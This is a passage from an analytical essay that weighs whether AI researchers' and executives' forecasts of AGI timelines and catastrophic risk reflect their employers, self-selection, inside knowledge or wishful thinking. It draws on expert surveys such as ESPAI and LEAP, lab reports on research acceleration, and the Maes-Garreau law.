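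Legg published his forecast before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and gained a stake in the company. By his own account, he had arrived at the 2025 date about ten years before publishing it. His reasons were technical. He expected computing power to stop being the obstacle, which left the problem of finding the right algorithms, and he thought neuroscience was narrowing that search. At the end of 2011, when he had a stake, he left the forecast unchanged.

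He has kept to the date since. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. The phrase he used in 2009, "roughly human level", could describe either. If he meant something closer to full AGI, his forecast is now several years later.

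Legg published his forecast before DeepMind existed, so the company's money can't have caused it, although a stake or a reputation might have discouraged him from changing it later. But he wasn't a neutral observer in 2009. He had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and proposed an organisation that would fund promising AGI teams the way venture capital firms fund start-ups.

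Whether he wanted AGI to come soon is less clear. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports that Legg ended a talk two months before his post with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. When Carl Shulman, a reader of the post, told Legg that the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum strongly disagreed with his dates, Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." He may only have been polite, but the reply is some evidence that his forecast was not wishful thinking.

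Shulman had also asked why other people with similar knowledge reached such different conclusions. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had estimates roughly similar to his. He conceded there was "quite likely a selection bias here", both in whom he had asked and in who bothered to study those subjects.

### People who were worried first

The same reasoning applies to people who work on AI safety. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career on its dangers, and someone who thinks it is near and safe might build it instead. Safety organisations will mostly attract people who think it is near and dangerous, so their staff would forecast early dates and high risk even if no donor had influenced them.

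People also leave jobs because of their beliefs. When a worried researcher resigns from a lab, as one did from Anthropic in September 2026, the average worry among the remaining staff falls slightly. If a safety organisation then hires that researcher, its average may rise, and the gap between the two employers widens even though nobody has changed their mind.

Legg is an unusually good case because he published numerical forecasts before he had a company. Most people who join a lab or a safety organisation probably never wrote down their expectations beforehand, and what they remember years later is weaker evidence because their current views may influence it.

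### What lab staff can see

Lab employees can use models that the public can't. They know which experiments failed and how much computing power the next model will get, and they can see how much of their own work AI agents are taking over. Until recently outsiders had only hints about most of this, but in autumn 2026 OpenAI published some of its internal figures.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had done less work in total than the humans. The company also said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix their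 experiments had noticed fewer people turning up, and one had stopped holding them.

OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on 18 November. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. A professor with a subscription to a public model could have noticed that agents were improving, but could not have measured how often they succeeded at a frontier lab's own research.

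These are a company's figures about itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, offers a better check because it looked inside a lab without working for it. Between August and October 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

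Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

METR's access also made it possible to compare what a company told the public with what it wrote in private, which critics of the labs can rarely do. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks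 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public statement was slightly more reserved than the private one, whereas hype would have made it bolder. But a company may have its own reasons for not wanting to announce that it has crossed a safety threshold, and a fundraising pitch might be bolder. It is more useful to compare Anthropic with METR, whose evaluators Anthropic didn't pay. They looked at Anthropic's internal data and estimated nearly the same speed as its own staff had privately. This suggests that, at least on this narrow question, what people had seen mattered more than whom they worked for. But the evaluators relied on Anthropic for the data, and how fast a lab is moving today is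 much easier to estimate than when AGI will arrive.

Outsiders also seem to change their forecasts when they learn what insiders know. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR's findings had moved many people towards shorter timelines, though this was his impression rather than a measurement (Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI).

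### How long the lead lasts

The models don't seem to stay secret for long. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two internal models on METR's chart of Anthropic's models had the same dates as public ones but scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. With scores rising by 29 points a year, that amounts to about three weeks of progress. This is one commenter's reading of a chart and covers only two models. Records of how staff use the models can stay private for longer. OpenAI's September report included success rates going back to January, so the public learned some of them eight months late.

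Inside knowledge that is only weeks or months ahead of the public's could justify a disagreement of decades if it shows that progress has become faster. Seeing a slightly better model three weeks early is, by itself, a reason to move your date by about three weeks. But someone who thought AGI needed another twenty years of progress at the old pace should expect it in ten if the pace has doubled and stays there.

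But people outside the labs could see that Anthropic had sped up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, pointed out that the change was visible from late 2025 in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure that combines many benchmark results. OpenAI's progress had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic was getting the same benefit a year later. METR guessed instead that AI's contribution to research caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The cause matters for timelines because a new training method might speed up progress only once, whereas AI that improves AI could keep speeding it up. The private data may be most valuable for working out which explanation is right.

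Inside knowledge can also be a reason to expect AGI later. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared outsiders' extrapolations from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, if benchmarks suggest that an agent can handle a forty-hour task, it would manage a task of a little over an hour. On this evidence, employees who watch agents fail at ordinary work every day should be less impressed than people who only follow the benchmarks. If these employees still expect AGI earlier, they must have other reasons.

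### Whether selection and knowledge rule out desire

Even if job choice explains the differences between groups, wishful thinking may still be behind them. AI Impacts lists general optimism, a tendency to expect good outcomes, among the things that draw people into AI. A student who longs for AGI might come to expect it soon for that reason and then join a lab, in which case the forecast was biased before the job began. A lab that hired many such students would have a staff who sincerely believed in dates that were too early. Legg's 2009 post rules out DeepMind's money as the original cause of his forecast, but it doesn't rule out wishful thinking.

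Inside knowledge has a similar problem, because employees interpret it with colleagues who may share their hopes. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, wishful thinking was stronger when the evidence was ambiguous. OpenAI said its September figures were consistent with many staff members' existing impression that agents were speeding up their research. Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence if they all joined because they expected AGI soon. METR's evaluators had no careers at Anthropic to protect, but people who choose to test AI for dangerous abilities may also expect those abilities sooner than most people do.

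Still, the colleagues don't all seem hopeful. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned about the dangers of AI that improves itself and hoped the industry would slow down, according to Fortune (2026). He had access to the same internal results as the company's optimists. Working among people who expect AGI in three years could make a new employee expect it too, even if many of those people fear it.

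## Do forecasts differ by employer?

If hope or money pushes people at AI companies to forecast early dates and low risk, their forecasts should differ from those of academics in the same field. In two large surveys that record where forecasters work, industry staff gave much the same answers as everyone else. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, that anyone who earns a living from AI forecasts early dates and little danger. It is weaker evidence about the leading labs, because one survey doesn't separate their employees from the rest of industry and the other reached only a few of them.

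### Industry and academia in ESPAI

The larger of the two is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They emailed everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) responded. Each respondent could claim $50 for the survey, which took about 15 minutes. Grace and colleagues promised in the invitation that results would be anonymous, so respondents had little reason to exaggerate for strategic purposes.

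Half of the respondents gave the probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves to get the 50% date of 2047. Assuming that HLMI would exist, respondents also divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. They then answered more direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

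On the direct questions, the median answer was 5% in both industry and academia. The table lists the medians for the five outcomes by employer, then by where respondents took their first degree.

| Outcome | Industry | Academia | Educated in Asia | Educated in North America | Educated elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
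| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Industry staff were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes but no less worried about catastrophe. If they were forecasting what they wanted, they should also have given catastrophe a lower probability. Equal medians can hide a modest difference, though, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If many people in each group answer exactly 5%, the medians can both be 5% even when the other answers differ.

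Forecasts differed more by region of education than by employer. On the direct questions about extinction, respondents educated in Asia gave a median of 10%, twice the figure for those educated in North America or Europe. They also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents as a group. The table doesn't adjust one characteristic for another, and the industry column is fairly similar to the Asian column. If companies employed more of the respondents educated in Asia, region of education might explain some of the small gap between industry and academia.

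The phrasing of the question affected forecasts more than region did. People who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% date 34 years away, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues assigned the two versions at random, so differences in beliefs or stakes between the two groups can't explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues break down the HLMI dates by region, years in the field and number of citations, but not by employer. However, they did look up several characteristics of 369 randomly chosen respondents, including whether each worked in industry or academia, and compared these with beliefs about when HLMI would arrive and how it would turn out. Most characteristics had no statistically significant association with the answers, and the exceptions they describe are gender and region. A gap of several decades between industry and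 academia would probably have shown up, but a gap of five years might not have, because the comparison by citations covers only 229 people and one by employer would presumably have had about as many.

"Industry" is also a broad category. It includes researchers at OpenAI as well as researchers at banks who publish papers on fraud detection and have almost no stake in when AGI arrives. If only the first group tends to forecast early AGI and low risk, averaging the two groups will make that tendency hard to see.

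### Four kinds of expert in LEAP

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the panel, LEAP, works and what its members predicted in the first three waves, which began in June 2025. The 339 experts in those waves were 76 people from the AI industry, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

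Experts receive about $167 for each monthly survey and can win prizes for accuracy. The prizes use a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. ESPAI paid people the same whatever they answered. Prizes give people little reason to be careful about a question on 2040, but they should discourage people from presenting their hopes as forecasts for next year.

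Of LEAP's 76 industry members, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 worked for other prominent AI companies or had contributed to leading models. The other 35 came from other sources, such as lists of computer scientists who turned out to work for a company. LEAP's industry group is therefore more relevant than ESPAI's, but only about a quarter of it works for the five companies with the most obvious stakes.

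The first three waves covered topics such as driverless taxis, AI's use of electricity and scores on mathematical benchmarks. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of the four expert groups on each forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. Murphy and colleagues regard this as close to what chance would produce, and say it "raises questions about popular narratives" that economists are sceptical of AI progress and company employees are optimistic about it.

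The experts disagreed mostly with people in their own group. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, but a quarter said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more.

### How much the 32 differences tell

Murphy and colleagues found 32 significant differences in 408 comparisons. At a 5% threshold, about 20 would be expected even if the four groups held identical views. If the comparisons were independent of each other, chance would be a poor explanation for the excess, because it would produce 32 or more significant results only about one time in a hundred.

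But the comparisons are far from independent. For driverless taxis alone, each person gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each of two years. Someone who believes in the technology will give high numbers for all six, so if the industry group happens to include a few enthusiasts, it may differ from the economists on all six. An unusual group also differs from each of the other three, which multiplies the false alarms again. The expected number is still 20, but the actual number can easily be much further from it. If false alarms came in clumps of six, chance would produce 32 or more more than one time in ten. So the institute's interpretation is reasonable, although the count alone can't establish it.

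A real but small difference between the groups would also fit the results. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons have less statistical power than those using the whole panel, so they are more likely to miss a real difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 57 industry professionals and 60 economists answered the second survey. Murphy and colleagues treat the gap between experts and the public as one of their main findings. In that comparison, a random expert predicts faster progress than a random member of the public about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. By a rough calculation, if industry staff and economists differed by that much, a comparison of 57 people with 60 would detect it only about one time in three.

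The low count rules out large differences between groups on most questions. If every pair of groups differed as much as experts and the public do, about a third of the comparisons, or well over a hundred, should have been significant. But a slight tendency for industry staff to predict faster progress could account for the extra 12. It would help to know which groups the 32 differences involve. If industry staff predicted faster progress in nearly all of those involving them, that would suggest such a tendency, whereas differences in both directions would suggest chance.

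LEAP's policy group also combines people with different aims. It includes staff of the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause on giant AI experiments in 2023, and of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, as well as people at Brookings and RAND who may have no cause to promote. If those who campaign about AI risk expect fast progress and the rest of the group expects slow progress, their forecasts will partly cancel out. Comparing LEAP's four groups therefore can't show whether safety advocates forecast early dates, even though they may want slower progress and early dates could help them raise money.

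Superforecasters are a helpful comparison because most of them have no professional stake in AI. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, predicted less progress in 26% and predicted more in 4%. Some gaps were large. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. A professional stake would push experts to predict more progress, but their knowledge of the field might too. Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts about drugs discovered with AI.

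The panel has since forecast AGI and catastrophe. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did (median 2047 against 2050). In the next wave, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. On both questions the superforecasters, who had no professional stake in AI, expected the more dramatic outcome, so people don't need such a stake to forecast early AGI or serious harm. The institute reported the experts as a single group both times, so these results don't show whether industry staff differ from other experts.

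### Forecasts of economic growth

A survey published in March 2026 asked similar groups about the economy. Its respondents included 69 academic economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers, along with highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predicted growth of about 2.0% for the medium run.

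Company employees gave the same median forecast as economists who don't depend on AI producing large economic gains. The employees have a reason to predict more growth, since their employers need those gains to justify what they spend on data centres. When asked to assume that AI comes to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts raised their growth forecast to around 4%, well short of the 20% a year that Amodei has described as a dream scenario for developing countries.

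The survey included just 27 company employees, so it could detect only a large difference. Growth forecasts can also miss differences in people's views about AI, because someone can expect AGI soon and still think that laws, habits and slow construction will delay its economic effects.

### Chief executives and the panel

The heads of AI companies differ from the experts much more than industry staff do. The table compares the company heads' public forecasts with the LEAP medians.

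| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI might be smarter than all humans by 2027 or 2028 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI perhaps in five to ten years, possibly nearer five |
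| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 80% chance of AGI before 2100; if it comes, 50% chance by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 80% chance of AGI before 2100; if it comes, 50% chance by 2047 |

The gap is even wider than it looks from the dates, because the experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. They give that an 80% chance, so their answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and about a 20% chance by 2039. Murphy and colleagues summarise the lab leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which is slightly inaccurate for Hassabis, whose range begins in 2030.

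Part of the gap comes from definitions. LEAP counts a system as AGI only if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that the system exists. Altman set no such conditions. An executive using an easier definition could be right about AGI in 2028 even if the panel is right about 2050, although Amodei's description seems too demanding to be met two decades before LEAP's.

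Another LEAP result shows how easily the comparison goes wrong. The survey asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" progress as the best-matching scenario, the one closest to what some lab leaders predict. Experts answered 23% on average, and the public answered 26%. Murphy and colleagues reported the experts' average as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But someone who thinks it very likely that a fifth of the panel will choose that scenario should answer 20%, and that isn't the same as giving rapid progress a 20% chance. The institute later corrected the wording.

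Altman's prediction about tiny companies is also hard to compare with expert forecasts. The economist Tyler Cowen told Altman that companies worth a billion dollars, run by two or three people with AI, might appear in about two and a half years, and Altman thought it could happen sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that three companies with at most five employees, each worth $10 billion, would exist by the end of 2032. Even someone who agreed with Altman would probably give a later date for that, because it requires three companies instead of one and ten times the value.

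Still, differences in wording can hardly explain a twenty-year gap. Industry staff on the panel mostly forecast like the other experts, so the leaders probably differ from industry staff in general too. Strategic speech would explain this, since the leaders speak to investors and recruits, while panellists answer a survey that rewards accuracy. If the leaders are speaking strategically, an executive's public forecast would reveal little about what people inside the company privately expect.

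The leaders may also know more, because they see results from unreleased models. Some of the 20 panellists at the five leading companies see them too, but most of the panel's industry members work elsewhere. Selection should be strongest among the leaders, because founding a company to build AGI takes more conviction than accepting a job at one. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind with Legg, who had already published his date of 2028. People with such convictions would give early dates even in private. The leaders may also be partly describing their plans when they forecast.

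If shares alone explained the leaders' early dates, employees with shares should forecast early dates too. It would therefore be most useful to compare a chief executive's forecasts with those of staff who see the same internal results. If leaders give early dates for strategic reasons, their staff should privately give later ones, but if the early dates come from inside knowledge, the staff's dates should be similar. LEAP is too small to test this because it has only twenty people at five companies, an average of four per company. Also, nobody in the table runs two of those companies, Meta and Nvidia.

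### Who answers

Industry staff were less likely to answer either survey. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of ESPAI's respondents and of people who had ignored the invitation. People in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among those who had ignored it. For LEAP, the gap is clearest in the share of people on the institute's lists who took part.

| Group, as first classified | People on the lists | Participants | Share |
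|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Staff of the top labs were even harder to recruit, making up 18% of LEAP's invitees but 8% of its respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI risk, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues defined such ties generously, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

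These response rates matter if the people who answer differ from their colleagues who don't. A lab employee who expects AGI in two years may be too busy to spend 44 minutes a month on a survey for $167. Those who have time may be less convinced that AGI is near, which would make their forecasts more like those of academics. But employees who are fascinated by AGI may also be the most willing to answer questions about it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

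Murphy and colleagues corrected for uneven response by giving more weight to underrepresented people and less to overrepresented ones. Lab staff rose from 8% to 16% of the weighted sample, and people with ties to effective altruism fell from 28% to 12%. The typical forecast didn't move, and the largest change was about 0.4 standard deviations. This is reassuring about the panel's overall medians, but less so about any one group. If lab staff and people worried about AI risk both lean towards fast progress, giving more weight to lab staff and less to the worried group would barely change the median. Weighting also relies on the uncertain assumption that the lab employees who answered think like those who didn't.

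### Who asks

The sponsors of these surveys have their own views on AI. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both finance work on AI risks, paid for ESPAI. Open Philanthropy also supported LEAP. Researchers at University College London criticised ESPAI for its sponsor and its framing. In their own survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, published in 2026, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry.

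That figure is compatible with ESPAI, in which more than half of the respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, because the two surveys used different questions. A researcher can think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. ESPAI's respondents seem to have felt much the same. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and more people were extremely concerned about it than about any other scenario. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong ranked seventh by the share who were extremely concerned.

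The criticism of the framing is stronger. Asking people for the probability of extinction encourages them to give a number, and a question that everyone received used "human extinction" as its example of an extremely bad outcome. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the experimenters asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to small probabilities, but Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to them. A median of 5% may therefore show little more than that respondents considered such an outcome unlikely but not negligible.

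ESPAI is better protected against bias in who took part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and payment attracted people who had no special interest in it. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so most were not committed to a cause. Those who had thought more about the question gave a higher median probability of extinction, 9% against 5%, but it isn't clear whether the thinking caused the worry or the reverse. The emails also named AI Impacts and linked to its earlier surveys, so a suspicious recipient could easily have found out who was asking.

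Industry staff and academics received the same questions, so a sponsor's influence on the wording should affect the level of the answers more than the gap between the two groups. If the framing doubled everyone's estimate of the probability of extinction, the groups would still match. But a sponsor could affect the gap by influencing who responds. Lab employees who think fears about AI are exaggerated may decline a survey from an organisation known for studying those fears, while their more worried colleagues accept. The industry respondents would then look as worried as the academics, even if the industry as a whole was not.

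## Do forecasts go with stated preferences?

A person's employer is only a rough guide to what they want, since a researcher at an AI company may dread AGI and a professor may long for it. A more direct test would ask people what they hope for and what they expect, then check whether the answers go together. Few surveys have asked AI experts about their preferences, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of those preferences with dated forecasts. In the data that exist, people who want AGI soon tend to worry less about its dangers. But one group expects AGI early although many of them fear it, which is hard to explain by wishful thinking.

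### Wanting AGI soon and thinking it controllable

Field asked 111 experts, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" They could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry professionals' answers varied more. Field writes that "36" of them preferred rapid development, which must mean 36%, because the survey included fewer than twenty people from industry. There was little agreement within or between professions.

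People who wanted AGI soon were more confident that humans can control AI than people who wanted nobody ever to build AGI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the first group gave an average of 3.4, slightly above the neutral 3, to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The second group gave it 1.8. Those who wanted AGI soon were also more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks and that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own.

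Desirability bias could produce this pattern. A researcher with an incurable disease might hope that AGI will find a treatment, and come to believe that the off switch will work because the alternative is too painful to consider. But a second researcher with no such hope might conclude on technical grounds that the off switch will work, and therefore see no reason to wait. That preference is belief-driven and not irrational. Both researchers would answer "soon" and agree with the statement, so Field's data can't distinguish them.

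The wording of the question makes the second explanation more likely. Asking when we "should" build AGI invites a judgement about policy, and a sensible person would take the danger into account. Someone who badly wants AGI but thinks it would kill everyone would probably answer "never" and be counted among those who don't want it. To measure desire separately, a researcher could ask how much people would like AGI to arrive soon if they knew it would be safe.

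Knowledge may also affect both answers. Of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for controlling AI systems that become more capable than their overseers, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read it. Field also gave each participant a randomly chosen text, either one of three warnings or a news article that didn't mention AGI. None changed people's beliefs much. If one had, asking again about the preferred date might have shown whether preferences follow beliefs.

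Field didn't ask when people expected AGI or how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so the survey can't show whether those who want AGI soon also expect it soon. The closest substitute is how people in different professions rated certain statements.

| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
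| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers mostly didn't want AGI soon, yet they were the most inclined to think that existing methods could produce it, which is the opposite of what wishful thinking would lead to. They were also the least inclined to call AGI too distant to worry about, but a worried person might reject that statement no matter when they expected AGI.

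These comparisons are based on very few people. Field emailed 1,090 experts and about 10% replied. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the respondents, or about ten people. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, because all of their average scores are multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7). Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study. By the same arithmetic, the industry scores seem to come from fourteen people, too few to show that people in industry are more dismissive of catastrophic risks than academics are.

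### The pace researchers would prefer

ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers that compared industry with academia, had a much larger sample. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so wanting their own laboratory to win shouldn't have influenced their answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the distribution of the 675 answers.

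| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

About 38% of the AI researchers surveyed wanted faster progress and 35% wanted slower progress. If these preferences affected their forecasts, they would push in opposite directions and much of the effect would cancel out in the average. The survey's forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 might therefore change little.

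Neither Grace and colleagues nor AI Impacts compared these preferences with people's timelines or risk forecasts, and no one else seems to have done so, though the anonymised answers are public. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions. If the selections were independent, about 415 of the 675 people also gave a date for HLMI, and nearly all of them gave a probability for an extremely bad outcome. A sample of 415 should be enough to detect a correlation as weak as about 0.14 between preferred pace and expected date.

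A link between wanting faster progress and giving a low risk would be no more informative than Field's result, because people who think AI is safe have less reason to slow it down. A link with dates would be more useful. Someone who expects HLMI in three years may want progress to slow so that there is time to prepare, while someone who expects it in a century may want to hurry. If beliefs shape preferences in this way, people who want faster progress would tend to expect HLMI later. If they expected it earlier instead, wishful thinking would become a more plausible explanation, although a general enthusiasm for AI could account for both answers.

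The published figures allow only a rough comparison over time. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, respondents' median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the expected date of HLMI moved from 2061 to 2060. The date should have moved later if researchers expected HLMI sooner the more they looked forward to it. By 2023 the expected date had moved another thirteen years earlier, while the median probability of an extremely good outcome stayed at 10%. Changes in optimism therefore don't explain the changes in the average date. However, each survey had different respondents, and ChatGPT came out between the last two.

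### Predictions and the predictor's lifespan

Another test relies on most people's wish to go on living. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about people who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, she had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted when this would be possible, and compared their dates with the years they would turn seventy. Brooks said the two matched, but Maes didn't keep the data.

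Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, retold the story in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. To check it, he collected predictions of the "Singularity", the arrival of AI with superhuman intelligence. About half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. This is weak support, because a young person who expects to live that long could predict almost any date this century and still fit the law. Kelly also suggested an explanation other than hope, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death.

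Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested a stricter version of the law, under which people predict that AI will arrive right at the end of their lives. They used an early version of the MIRI collection of public predictions, with 95 dates for human-level AI, and could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only twelve of those 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 17% would do so by chance if predictions were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after death. In an earlier analysis of the collection, which used a lifespan of 80 years for everyone, 31 of 65 predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 after it.

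AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a simpler test on the same collection. If people expect AI just before they die, a seventy-year-old should predict a much shorter wait than a thirty-year-old. Age and predicted wait should then have a strong negative correlation, close to −1 if everyone followed the law exactly. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero. Similarly, among the 208 ESPAI respondents whom Grace and colleagues compared by time in the field, veterans and newcomers gave about the same dates for HLMI, although the veterans were presumably older.

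AI Impacts takes the result as evidence that wishful thinking doesn't strongly determine AI predictions. That goes a little far, because the test can detect only the wish to escape death. As AI Impacts points out, human-level AI wouldn't save anyone from death by itself. Copying a mind into a computer might, so Maes could have been right about the people she studied. Someone who wants AGI to get rich would hope for it long before old age, and the test would probably miss that.

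AI Impacts also suggests checking whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society expect it sooner. ESPAI has both answers from up to 1,700 people, but the only published evidence is indirect and comes from a comparison by region. Respondents educated in Asia gave earlier dates and were more hopeful of an extremely good outcome, which is consistent with wishful thinking, but they were also the most worried about extinction.

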